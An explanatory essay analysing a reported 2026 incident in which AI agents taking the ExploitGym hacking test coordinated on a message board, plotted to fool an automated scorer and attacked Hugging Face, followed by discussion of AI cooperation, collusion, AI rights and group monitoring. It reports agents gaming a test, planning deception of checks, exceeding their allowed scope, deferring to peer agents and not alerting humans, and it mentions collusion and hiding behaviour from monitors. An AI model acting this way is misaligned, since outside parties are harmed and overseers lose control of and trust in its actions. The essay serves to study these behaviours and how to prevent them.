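The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not lead to the flag. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed that it could leave messages where other agents would see them and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

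These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Most agents on the message board had the same problem. Within hours they had worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks, but they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent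 had found its flag, so this work did not improve the agents' scores.

An agent's motive depends on what it believed, though, even if the belief was mistaken. Agents that had seen a flag they had not earned called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. Few of the other agents had an easy pass to lose either. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

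### How the investigators studied the agents' reasoning

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full chains of thought. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, producing well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked parts of it by hand.

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, the same model that analyzed the transcripts, and the rest ran on a model that OpenAI has not released. The investigators found no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. They did find errors, and noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If an agent described itself as serving its peers, Sol may have reported this as fact.

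OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest, including some of the clearest mentions of altruism. They could not question the unreleased model, and how training had produced its behaviour was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but nearly all the transcripts came from those that had used the board, so the transcripts cannot show how the other agents would have treated a peer in need.

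One advantage of the chains of thought as evidence is that the agents don't seem to have written them for an audience. The agents expected a scorer to read the record of their actions, but they planned their cheating openly in their reasoning, and the investigators saw no sign that they were interested in altering that reasoning. An agent is unlikely to fake generosity for a reader in the same paragraph where it plans to deceive that reader.

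### The reasons agents gave for joining the attack

The investigators had Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most agents joined. Sol could give an agent more than one label.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
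| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

Sol also labeled each agent with a main motive. For about 60% of agents it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely, and they found these two motives hard to tell apart.

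The table suggests that most agents joined the attack because they thought it would help with their own tasks. This is weaker evidence against concern for peers than it seems, because an agent that wanted its peers to pass would have wanted the same information about the scorer, and Sol would have given it the same label. The last row may overstate concern for peers, because it combines helping them for their own sake with helping them in the hope of a return. The labels also cover only the decision to attack Hugging Face, which came after agents had been helping one another on the board for more than two days.

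### Sharing without bargaining

Most of that help was information. Agents posted discoveries and tools that often did not clearly benefit their own tasks, and some wrote up their notes for others as their own runs were ending. The agent that started the board gave a file of its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra described an agent that had a solvable task and solved it legitimately. It then used its genuine flag to confirm for the others that their method of producing flags was correct.

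If the agents had only been trading favours, we would expect them to have kept track of who owed what. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, but these made up a very small part of the board's activity. They also didn't notice free-riding, where an agent works only on its own task while urging others to do the research that everybody needs. Agents did prefer work that would also help them, and a few stayed with their own tasks, but many took whatever job was open without asking whether they would benefit.

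However, sharing a discovery takes only a short message, and another agent may improve the discovery and post the result. A selfish agent with days of work ahead could therefore reasonably share everything it found. Cases in which an agent had something to lose by helping, or could not gain from it, are more informative.

### Who took the risks

Some of the board's research required agents to risk their own runs. One kind of experiment returned information about the scorer only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could never use the result. If the experiment went wrong, it could also spoil the submission. Another kind could leave an agent unable to finish its task.

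The danger was real. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its system and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. On another occasion, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Just afterward, another agent warned the board to abandon a risky test. The investigators did not confirm that the test had stopped the seven agents.

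But the agents that volunteered often thought they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told poisoned ones that their scores were already worthless. One agent, EARLY, still had a very large budget and worried about throwing it away. After others urged it on, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This makes the sacrifices much weaker evidence that the agents cared about one another. Suppose an agent can volunteer for an experiment that would raise each of 100 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point, which is one extra pass on average, but would lose its own chance by doing so. An agent with a 50% chance of passing should volunteer only if it values a peer's pass at least half as much as its own, while an agent that puts its own chance at 1% needs to value a peer's pass only a hundredth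 as much. Almost any concern for the others would be enough to make the second agent volunteer, and so would a slight tendency to agree to requests.

Agent 49903, which first proposed collecting information about the scorer in this way, still had a score to protect. As its own submission approached, it prepared a more ambitious version of the test. It then reasoned that the test would help only in the "remaining <5%" of cases, while the risk to its submission was "maybe >20%". It removed the test minutes before submitting.

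In its reasoning, 49903 compares the two percentages as if they applied to the same agent. Suppose the result had a 5% chance of letting 100 peers pass. On average, five more peers would pass, while 49903 would lose roughly 0.2 of a pass. It should have gone ahead if it valued a peer's pass even a twenty-fifth as much as its own. Either it valued their passes less than that, or it did not expect many peers to benefit, since the board already had good evidence that its existing method worked. We can't be sure from one agent's decision how the others would have chosen.

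For each request to run a dangerous experiment, investigators could use the existing transcripts to record whether the agent thought it had already failed, how much budget it had left, how many peers it expected to help, and whether it agreed to run the experiment. If agents with a good chance of passing almost always refused, their concern for peers was weak at best.

### A common subgoal, or concern for peers?

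A common subgoal explains most of what the agents did together. Nearly all of them wanted a general way past the scorer, and each could use one and pass without stopping the others from doing the same. The argument from crowds predicts cooperation under these conditions, which were missing when Anthropic's three Claude copies fought over a codebase. OpenAI likewise writes that the agents had "powerful incentives to communicate". The board let them keep notes, build on one another's discoveries and pool the computing power of separate runs.

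The coordinator that gave out the most assignments behaved much as this explanation predicts. It sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the programs they had to exploit, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none.

A common subgoal is a weaker explanation for the help agents gave at the end of their runs. An agent about to submit its answer cannot use anything posted to the board afterwards. Several agents helped at this point, knowing that they would get nothing back. One wrote, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." The agent that had already solved its task could not improve its score by helping either.

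Concern for peers fits these cases, but it looks more like concern for the group than for each individual, because recruiters pressed particular agents to give up their runs for the sake of the rest. An agent that cares about the group can still treat one member as expendable. When an agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment and then asked for two more hours, a recruiter replied that the result would save "hundreds". Some of the volunteers could also have been selfish agents keeping to a plan they would have accepted in advance, but that would explain 49903 poorly.

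Researchers could separate the two explanations by recreating the end of a run with a harmless task and varying whether the peer will ever learn who helped it. Perrault and Wilder propose this kind of change and also suggest that, instead of resources, agents could give one another tasks they seem to enjoy. A resource might later benefit the giver through a grateful partner with similar goals, while a pleasant task probably would not.

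### What training may have taught them

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training. It trains its leading models to work in teams, using a tool that lets one model start several others, give them parts of a job and exchange messages with them. Looking back through its training records, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without this tool had found their own ways to communicate. The earliest message it dates is a May 12 note in which an agent asked others for a missing file. Training then reinforced such behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

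This would explain why the agents recognised the board's use so quickly and why many wrote excitedly about finding others. It would also explain why an agent might go on helping after finishing its own task, since a trained habit continues even when it is no longer useful. But it leaves open whether the agents had learned only a habit or had come to value the group's success.

It is also unclear how training would teach an agent to risk its own score. One hypothesis is that OpenAI rewarded agents for their team's total, as it did with OpenAI Five. Training could then reinforce a sacrifice that helped the others more than it hurt the agent. OpenAI has said that it trains models to collaborate, but it does not explain in its published account how it divides the reward. Ordinary training with helper agents might not teach this behavior, because a helper that only reports back to the agent in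 charge has no answer of its own to submit and so never learns to give one up.

Generosity could also have spread without a team reward. In OpenAI's invented example of a typical message, an agent gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. If messages like this brought back useful answers, training would reinforce the whole message, including the answer given away. Agents trained this way might share freely, but they would have no particular reason to try an experiment that could end their own run.

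Experimental evidence for the training explanation is weak. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced parts of the incident, added a line to the agents' instructions telling them that they had been trained to collaborate. The agents then asked other agents for help much more often. The study rightly calls this "crude evidence". Telling a model that it has been trained to do something is close to asking it to do it, so the result supports obedience to instructions about as well as it supports a trained habit of collaborating.

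Unplanned cooperation is not limited to OpenAI's unreleased model. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents that had separate objectives, no shared reward and no instruction to help one another. An agent could do another a favour by skipping the required review of a change, even if the change broke a third party's service. Across four models, agents did such favours in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another. These results suggest that a general readiness to help whoever asks could account for part of what happened in July. They do not refute OpenAI's explanation, because Anthropic and others may train their models in similar ways to OpenAI.

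The most direct evidence would be the reward rules from training and versions of the model saved at different stages. If agents became more willing to give up a score after team training began, and only when they shared a reward, the team-reward hypothesis would be hard to dispute. OpenAI has locked away the unreleased model and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use it, so nobody can run this test for now.

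### Following a coordinator

Agents on the board gave one another orders, and many obeyed. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that led back to this coordinator. Agents also announced holds and vetoes, which others usually respected, although no human had authorized any agent to issue orders, holds or vetoes.

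Agents sometimes obeyed other agents against their own judgement. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems would cause real harm outside its task. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. KAM1196A's first reason for agreeing to its experiment was similar: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

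According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training models to work under another agent's direction played an important part in this deference. Such training could lead agents to make sacrifices even if none of them learned to value the group. If a helper is rewarded when the agent in charge succeeds, it can usually earn the reward by following instructions, without understanding how its work contributes. On the board, it would then follow an instruction to give up its run as it would any other.

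But nobody ordered the agent that opened the board to do so. The first agents to collect information about the scorer did so in response to a suggestion, not an assignment, and before the main coordinator took up the project. Other agents ignored requests to pause or, like KAM1196A, tried to delay. When KAM1196A decided to go ahead, its reasons included fairness, its promise, the value of the result to many others, and pressure from the recruiter.

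Researchers could test whether agents act from obedience or concern for the group by giving them the same request in four versions, with or without a coordinator's order, and with either two or two hundred peers standing to gain. An obedient agent would respond mainly to the order, while an agent that cared about the group would respond mainly to the number of peers and would help two hundred of them without being told to.

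### Swarm, self and story

Three further explanations concern how the agents understood their situation. Many called the group a "swarm" or a "collective", and the blog post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that these words changed how they behaved. It draws on research showing that a language model can identify with its weights, its current conversation or its whole model family, and that context can easily shift it from one to another. An agent that read messages addressed to members of a swarm might see itself as a member, defer to the others, and write messages that drew the next agent into the group.

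This could help explain how quickly agents joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part in it. It cannot explain how the cooperation began, since the agents that first planned to contact others used neutral phrases such as "other agents". The collective language may also have come after the cooperation, as people who have worked together for a week begin to say "the team". The post proposes checking whether the language became more collective over time, and whether the agents that used it also deferred more. A commenter thought simple reciprocity was more likely, and the post's author agreed that it better fitted at least one of the published excerpts. In that excerpt, an agent considers helping a peer although its own task will not benefit, because the collective may find a general solution if someone has time to spare.

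Another hypothesis is that the agents did not distinguish sharply between themselves and others. Developers reward a model for producing text that leads to success, and the same model produces the text of every agent that runs on it. An agent may therefore treat a message from another copy much like its own notes and continue it instead of answering it. The handover between the board's founder and the newcomer with the same task looks like an example, because the newcomer thought of the founder as its predecessor and carried on with the founder's projects.

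Elsewhere, however, the agents carefully distinguished themselves from one another. They chose distinct names, and after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, some began to sign their messages so that nobody could impersonate them. EARLY weighed a benefit to the "team" against "our chance", meaning its own, a dilemma it would not have faced if it could not tell itself from its peers. Researchers could test for a weaker form of this confusion by giving an agent identical notes and attributing them to its own earlier work, to a copy or to an unrelated model. If the agent only weakly distinguishes itself from its copies, notes attributed to itself and to a copy should influence it equally.

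The language of the board may also have come from stories. Agents wrote of sacrifice and "permadeath", a video game term for a character's permanent death. An essay in the newsletter Contraptions, written with the help of AI, argues that such words can be convenient fictions. An agent may write about helping its peers because this is an efficient way to organise shared work, without feeling anything like solidarity. The essay compares this to an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot runs a power station perfectly because it believes in a false religion.

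Role-play would explain the drama better than any of the other hypotheses. It explains less well why the plot was about loyalty, since stories about groups in danger also contain deserters and traitors. A role can also guide real choices. An agent that plays a loyal comrade whenever it meets other agents in difficulty, and gives up its score each time, behaves the same as one that values loyalty. The two would differ only if the role depended on the wording. The essay proposes changing an agent's narration while keeping everything else fixed, to see whether its actions change too.

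### One experiment for seven explanations

One harmless experiment could cover much of this. An agent with a fair chance of passing a test has a few minutes left, which it can use either to check its own answer or to collect information that only other agents will be able to use. For each explanation, the table gives the change to the experiment that should reduce helping most if that explanation is right.

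| Explanation | Change that should reduce helping |
|---|---|
| Common subgoal | Compare with agents that can still use the information themselves; helping should be much rarer when they can't |
| Concern for peers | Tell the agent that its peers have already passed |
| Habit from team training | Use a version of the model from before that training |
| Obedience | Remove the coordinator's request but leave the peers' need visible |
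| Swarm identity | Replace "swarm" and "collective" with neutral terms |
| Weak boundary between self and other | Say that the messages come from an unrelated model |
| Role-play | Describe the choice in dry technical language |

More than one change might work, because the explanations are compatible. Team training could have produced both obedience and a weak concern for peers, and the word "swarm" could have strengthened both. Any single result could also be interpreted in other ways, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several changes that rest on different assumptions. They also warn that results from one setting may not carry over to another, because today's models are so sensitive to how a task is framed.

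### Why did help go to peers and not to people?

The agents helped one another, but they did not help Hugging Face or the people in charge of them. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Yet when Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts, they found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of those agents did.

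General altruism doesn't fit this well, because an agent that cared about everyone would have given some weight to the company it was breaking into. Concern only for other agents would fit, and so would a common subgoal, since peers could help an agent get past the scorer, while a human would have stopped the attempt. But agents that saw people as opponents should have thought about how to hide from them, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of this. Nearly all the agents' plans to deceive were aimed at automated checks, though Sol did most of the searching and may have missed some.

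The agents' original instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, so an agent that simply did as it was told would never have joined the attack. Obedience can explain why agents joined only if we also assume that they gave more weight to the latest instruction, or to the one that came from an agent still there to repeat it.

The agents probably helped one another in large part because their peers were present, asked for help and answered messages, while no person was there to ask. One agent that came across stolen material considered reporting it and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another thought that reporting was not part of its task. None of the agents looked for a way to reach a person, and a few took their worries to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. Agents also used their peers' behaviour as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside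 its intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

Some agents acted on behalf of people. OpenAI quotes agents that read the board, called the hacking unethical and left, and describes others that took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. The first agent accepted the veto. These agents therefore had some regard for people, but it rarely outweighed the project.

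The setting also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. With ChatGPT's instructions and software, the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold. A fixed preference for other agents over people should not depend so heavily on the surrounding instructions, although the test did not measure loyalty to peers. A more direct test would give the agents an easy way to contact a person, and have both people and agents post requests for help on the same board. If the agents still helped only one another, it could not be because they had no human to turn to.

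## Does it matter which kind of cooperation it is?

Suppose two AI agents have been hiding each other's mistakes, and their developer wants one of them to report the other. That agent expects future favours from its partner worth 4 points. If those favours are its only reason for staying silent, the developer can get a report by offering more than 4 points, or by moving the partner to another project so that the favours stop. Now suppose the agent also cares about its partner, and counts each point the partner loses as half a point of its own. If the partner would lose 10 points from a report, the developer has to offer more than 9. Moving the partner would end the favours, but the developer would still have to offer more than 5.

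### When the incentives change

Developers can start and stop instrumental cooperation without knowing much about what the agents want, as long as they control something the agents need. They can also correct badly set incentives. But the cooperation is only as reliable as the incentives. It may end when a project reaches a last day the agents knew about, when one agent no longer needs the other, or when an outsider offers more.

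Terminal cooperation survives such changes, but only as far as the agents' concern extends. This is useful if their shared goal is also good for people. Two agents that both want a hospital's power supply to stay on will keep helping each other when nobody is checking. The same persistence is dangerous if the agents are loyal only to each other, or if their shared goal is mistaken. Changing the incentives won't correct a mistaken final goal, and the agents may resist retraining to protect it.

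### Creatures too weak to resist

A cooperative AI may still not cooperate with people. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. They could own nothing securely, since they would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and only human kindness would protect them.

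Hume thought this was plainly the position of animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the peoples they called Indians in the same way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. So the stronger party may abandon justice because it believes it is overwhelmingly strong, even if it is not.

Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and links it to the idea that justice requires roughly equal power. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures are rational enough to obey, to give up possessions and to resent their position. They are still not full members of society, because they neither help make its rules nor benefit from them. If AIs became much stronger than people, people could be in this position while the AIs dealt justly with one another.

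Theories that base morality on agreements for mutual advantage have the same problem. Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who keep agreements because being known for doing so benefits them, have no reason to make one with someone who can neither help nor harm them. Other contract theories, such as John Rawls's, are based on what people would agree to if they didn't know how strong they would be. That agreement would probably protect the weak, but an agent that already knows it is strong needs a further reason to keep to it.

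Concern for others could provide the reason. Hume also imagined people who cared about everyone's interests as much as their own. They would need no promises or property, because each would help others, weak or strong, without being asked, unless helping would hurt the helper more than it benefited the other person. In the terms used here, they put a weight of 1 on one another's points.

Hume thought that justice among people widens as more groups find it useful to deal with one another. On that view, AIs that care only about their own goals will extend justice to people for as long as they find it useful to deal with them.

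### The case for giving AIs rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that law could keep cooperation worthwhile. They start from the fact that an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing an unwanted goal can delete or retrain it, with the state's backing. A capable AI that expects this has reason to attack first, and so do people who expect the AI to attack. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means trying to disable the other side for good, and the payoffs are a thousand times those used here.

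Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would help much on its own. Such a right makes AIs better off only by making people worse off, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it eventually.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and keep what it earned. Courts couldn't enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. But they can enforce small trades, and the prospect of more trades gives both sides a reason not to attack. In the paper's model, each trade brings each side 3 points and a successful surprise attack brings 5,000 once,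 so after 1,667 trades a side has gained more from trading than it would have from attacking.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just raise the number of trades needed. But discounting could also mean that no number of trades is enough. If a point in the next round is worth *d* points now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which reaches 5,000 only when *d* is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000. Whether this is a serious difficulty depends on how often the two sides trade, because a thousand trades a day would require far less patience than one a year.

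Even with enough patience, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help here too, by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence comes from groups that could still hurt each other, so it is little help in predicting what happens when one side can no longer hurt the other.

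Rights would also give AIs something to lose, which would make punishment possible. Courts could fine an AI or bar it from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, because many copies acting together could upset the balance the argument depends on.

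### Would people have anything to sell?

An AI that does everything better than people might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that has the goal of finding prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, so that it can use every chip to find primes.

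Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need. An AI short of energy would rather maintain its own servers than leave people the energy they need to live. The argument also fails for an AI that is so powerful it could win a war with almost no losses, or that has so much of everything that human work saves it nothing. They expect AIs to remain below that level for a long time, and think giving rights to an AI above it would make no difference.

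The lawyer's example shows that hiring people can be better than ignoring them. But a strong agent, like Arbital's paperclip maker, could also take what they own, and the example doesn't show that hiring them is better than that.

Suppose a stronger party gains 3 points a year by trading with a weaker one, and values each year's gain at 0.95 of the previous year's. Trading forever is worth 3/0.05 = 60 points to it. The weaker party's resources are worth 100 points, but the stronger party can get them only by winning a fight, and fighting ends the trade.

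| | Chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Value of taking | Value of trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat stronger | 60% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Much stronger | 95% | 5 | 90 | 60 |
| Much stronger, but the loser can destroy half the resources | 95% | 5 | 42.5 | 60 |

The trade is equally good in all three cases, so the weaker party can lose its safety without becoming any less useful. It can become safe again by reducing what the stronger party would gain from conquest. Salib and Goldstein suggest a similar measure, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which might hurt AIs much more than people. But if the weaker party's work became worth only 1 point a year, trading would be worth 20, and taking would be worth more than trading in every row of the table.

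Some concern for the weaker party would also change the much stronger party's choice. Suppose the weaker party would also gain 60 points from trade and would lose 100 if defeated. The stronger party then prefers to trade if it gives the other's points a weight of at least 0.19. But general goodwill doesn't guarantee respect for what others own. If the stronger party could get 1,000 points from the same resources and the weaker party refused to sell, it would take them even with a weight of 1.

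### Values, mechanisms or separation

Developers could try to give AIs cooperative values, build institutions that make cooperation pay, or stop agents from coordinating without permission.

The case for shared values is strongest where institutions can't enforce cooperation, such as when nobody is watching or when AIs have become too strong to punish. But it is hard to check that training has produced the intended values. Agents that care about others can also be easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues found with the guilty agents they trained. Hammond and colleagues note that even AIs that faithfully serve their owners may come into conflict if their owners' interests diverge.

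The Foresight Institute's book chapter *Welcome New Players* argues for institutions. Philosophers have never settled what is good for people, and the goals of future AIs may keep changing, so the chapter recommends rules under which agents with different goals can gain from one another only by consent. Its model is the United States Constitution, which sets officials against one another instead of relying on their virtue. In *CoopEval*, contracts led even self-interested language models to cooperate.

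Such a system needs someone to enforce the rules. According to a Foresight Institute chapter, it can break down if one party grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Limiting the size of each AI may not be enough to prevent this. If a hundred AIs each control 0.6% of the world's resources and people control the other 40%, the AIs together hold a majority even though no single one is dangerous. The institute also warns that AIs may cooperate better than people can, because they can read one another's code and make binding commitments.

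Separating agents would make such coalitions harder to form, and it requires no knowledge of the agents' motives. But it gives up the benefits of teamwork and may fail. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart in July 2026. Agents can also act together without exchanging messages. Copies may make the same choice because they reason alike, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that something in a shared codebase or on a popular website could trigger the same misbehaviour in many agents at once.

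The three approaches can support one another because each has a different weakness. For example, institutions need some agents that will report rule-breaking, and separation makes it harder for those agents to collude with the agents they watch.

### Too little cooperation and too much

A developer who tries to get AIs to cooperate in one setting may get cooperation in another, where it is unwanted. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways for a group of AIs to go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete or work independently.

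In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that training against one of these problems can make another worse. The table shows what it expects from three kinds of training.

| Training | What it may encourage |
|---|---|
| Agents work as a team, often under another agent's direction | Obeying the group, colluding, and writing terse messages that people can't follow |
| Agents share a task, but each earns reward for its own contribution | Free-riding, claiming undue credit, and hiding work so that others can't copy it |
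| Agents compete, for example to make money | Fighting, exploiting others, and seeking power over them |

Most of these are predictions, and the best evidence concerns competition. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AIs run rival vending businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The cartels show that the categories can overlap, since agents trained to compete may find that colluding makes the most money.

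Resistance to other agents is also hard to get right. An agent that ignores its peers is less likely to join them in an attack, but according to the foundation, it may also pursue its task so stubbornly that it fights over small conflicts or resists human correction. Adding another language model to penalise bad behaviour would not remove the problem. If the behaviour still earns a high reward, training may teach agents to do it less visibly or to collude to hide it from the grading model.

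### Harm to people outside the group

Agents that cooperate can harm others whether or not they care about each other. Suppose two agents each gain 2 points if they cooperate instead of competing, and a customer loses 10 points as a result. An agent that cared only about itself and the customer would prefer not to collude if it valued each of the customer's points at more than 0.2 of its own. An agent that also valued its partner's points as much as its own would count a gain of 4, so it would need to value the customer's points at more than 0.4 of its own. Concern for a partner can therefore make collusion harder to prevent, unless concern for outsiders grows too.

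Agents can do harm together without sharing a goal. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking parts, then gave them to other copies. A copy could do its part with no indication of the operation's purpose.

Several precautions therefore make sense whatever motivates the agents. Developers should test agents in groups, because a group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. The foundation also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that accept correction individually may not accept it as a group. Monitoring systems should look at the agents' combined work, since checking each agent separately would miss a campaign like GTG-1002's. Limiting what agents can access also reduces the damage they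 can do together.

The foundation also recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from another family. A monitor from the same family might favour the agents it watches or expect to gain by protecting them. Even an honest one might make the same mistake as they do.
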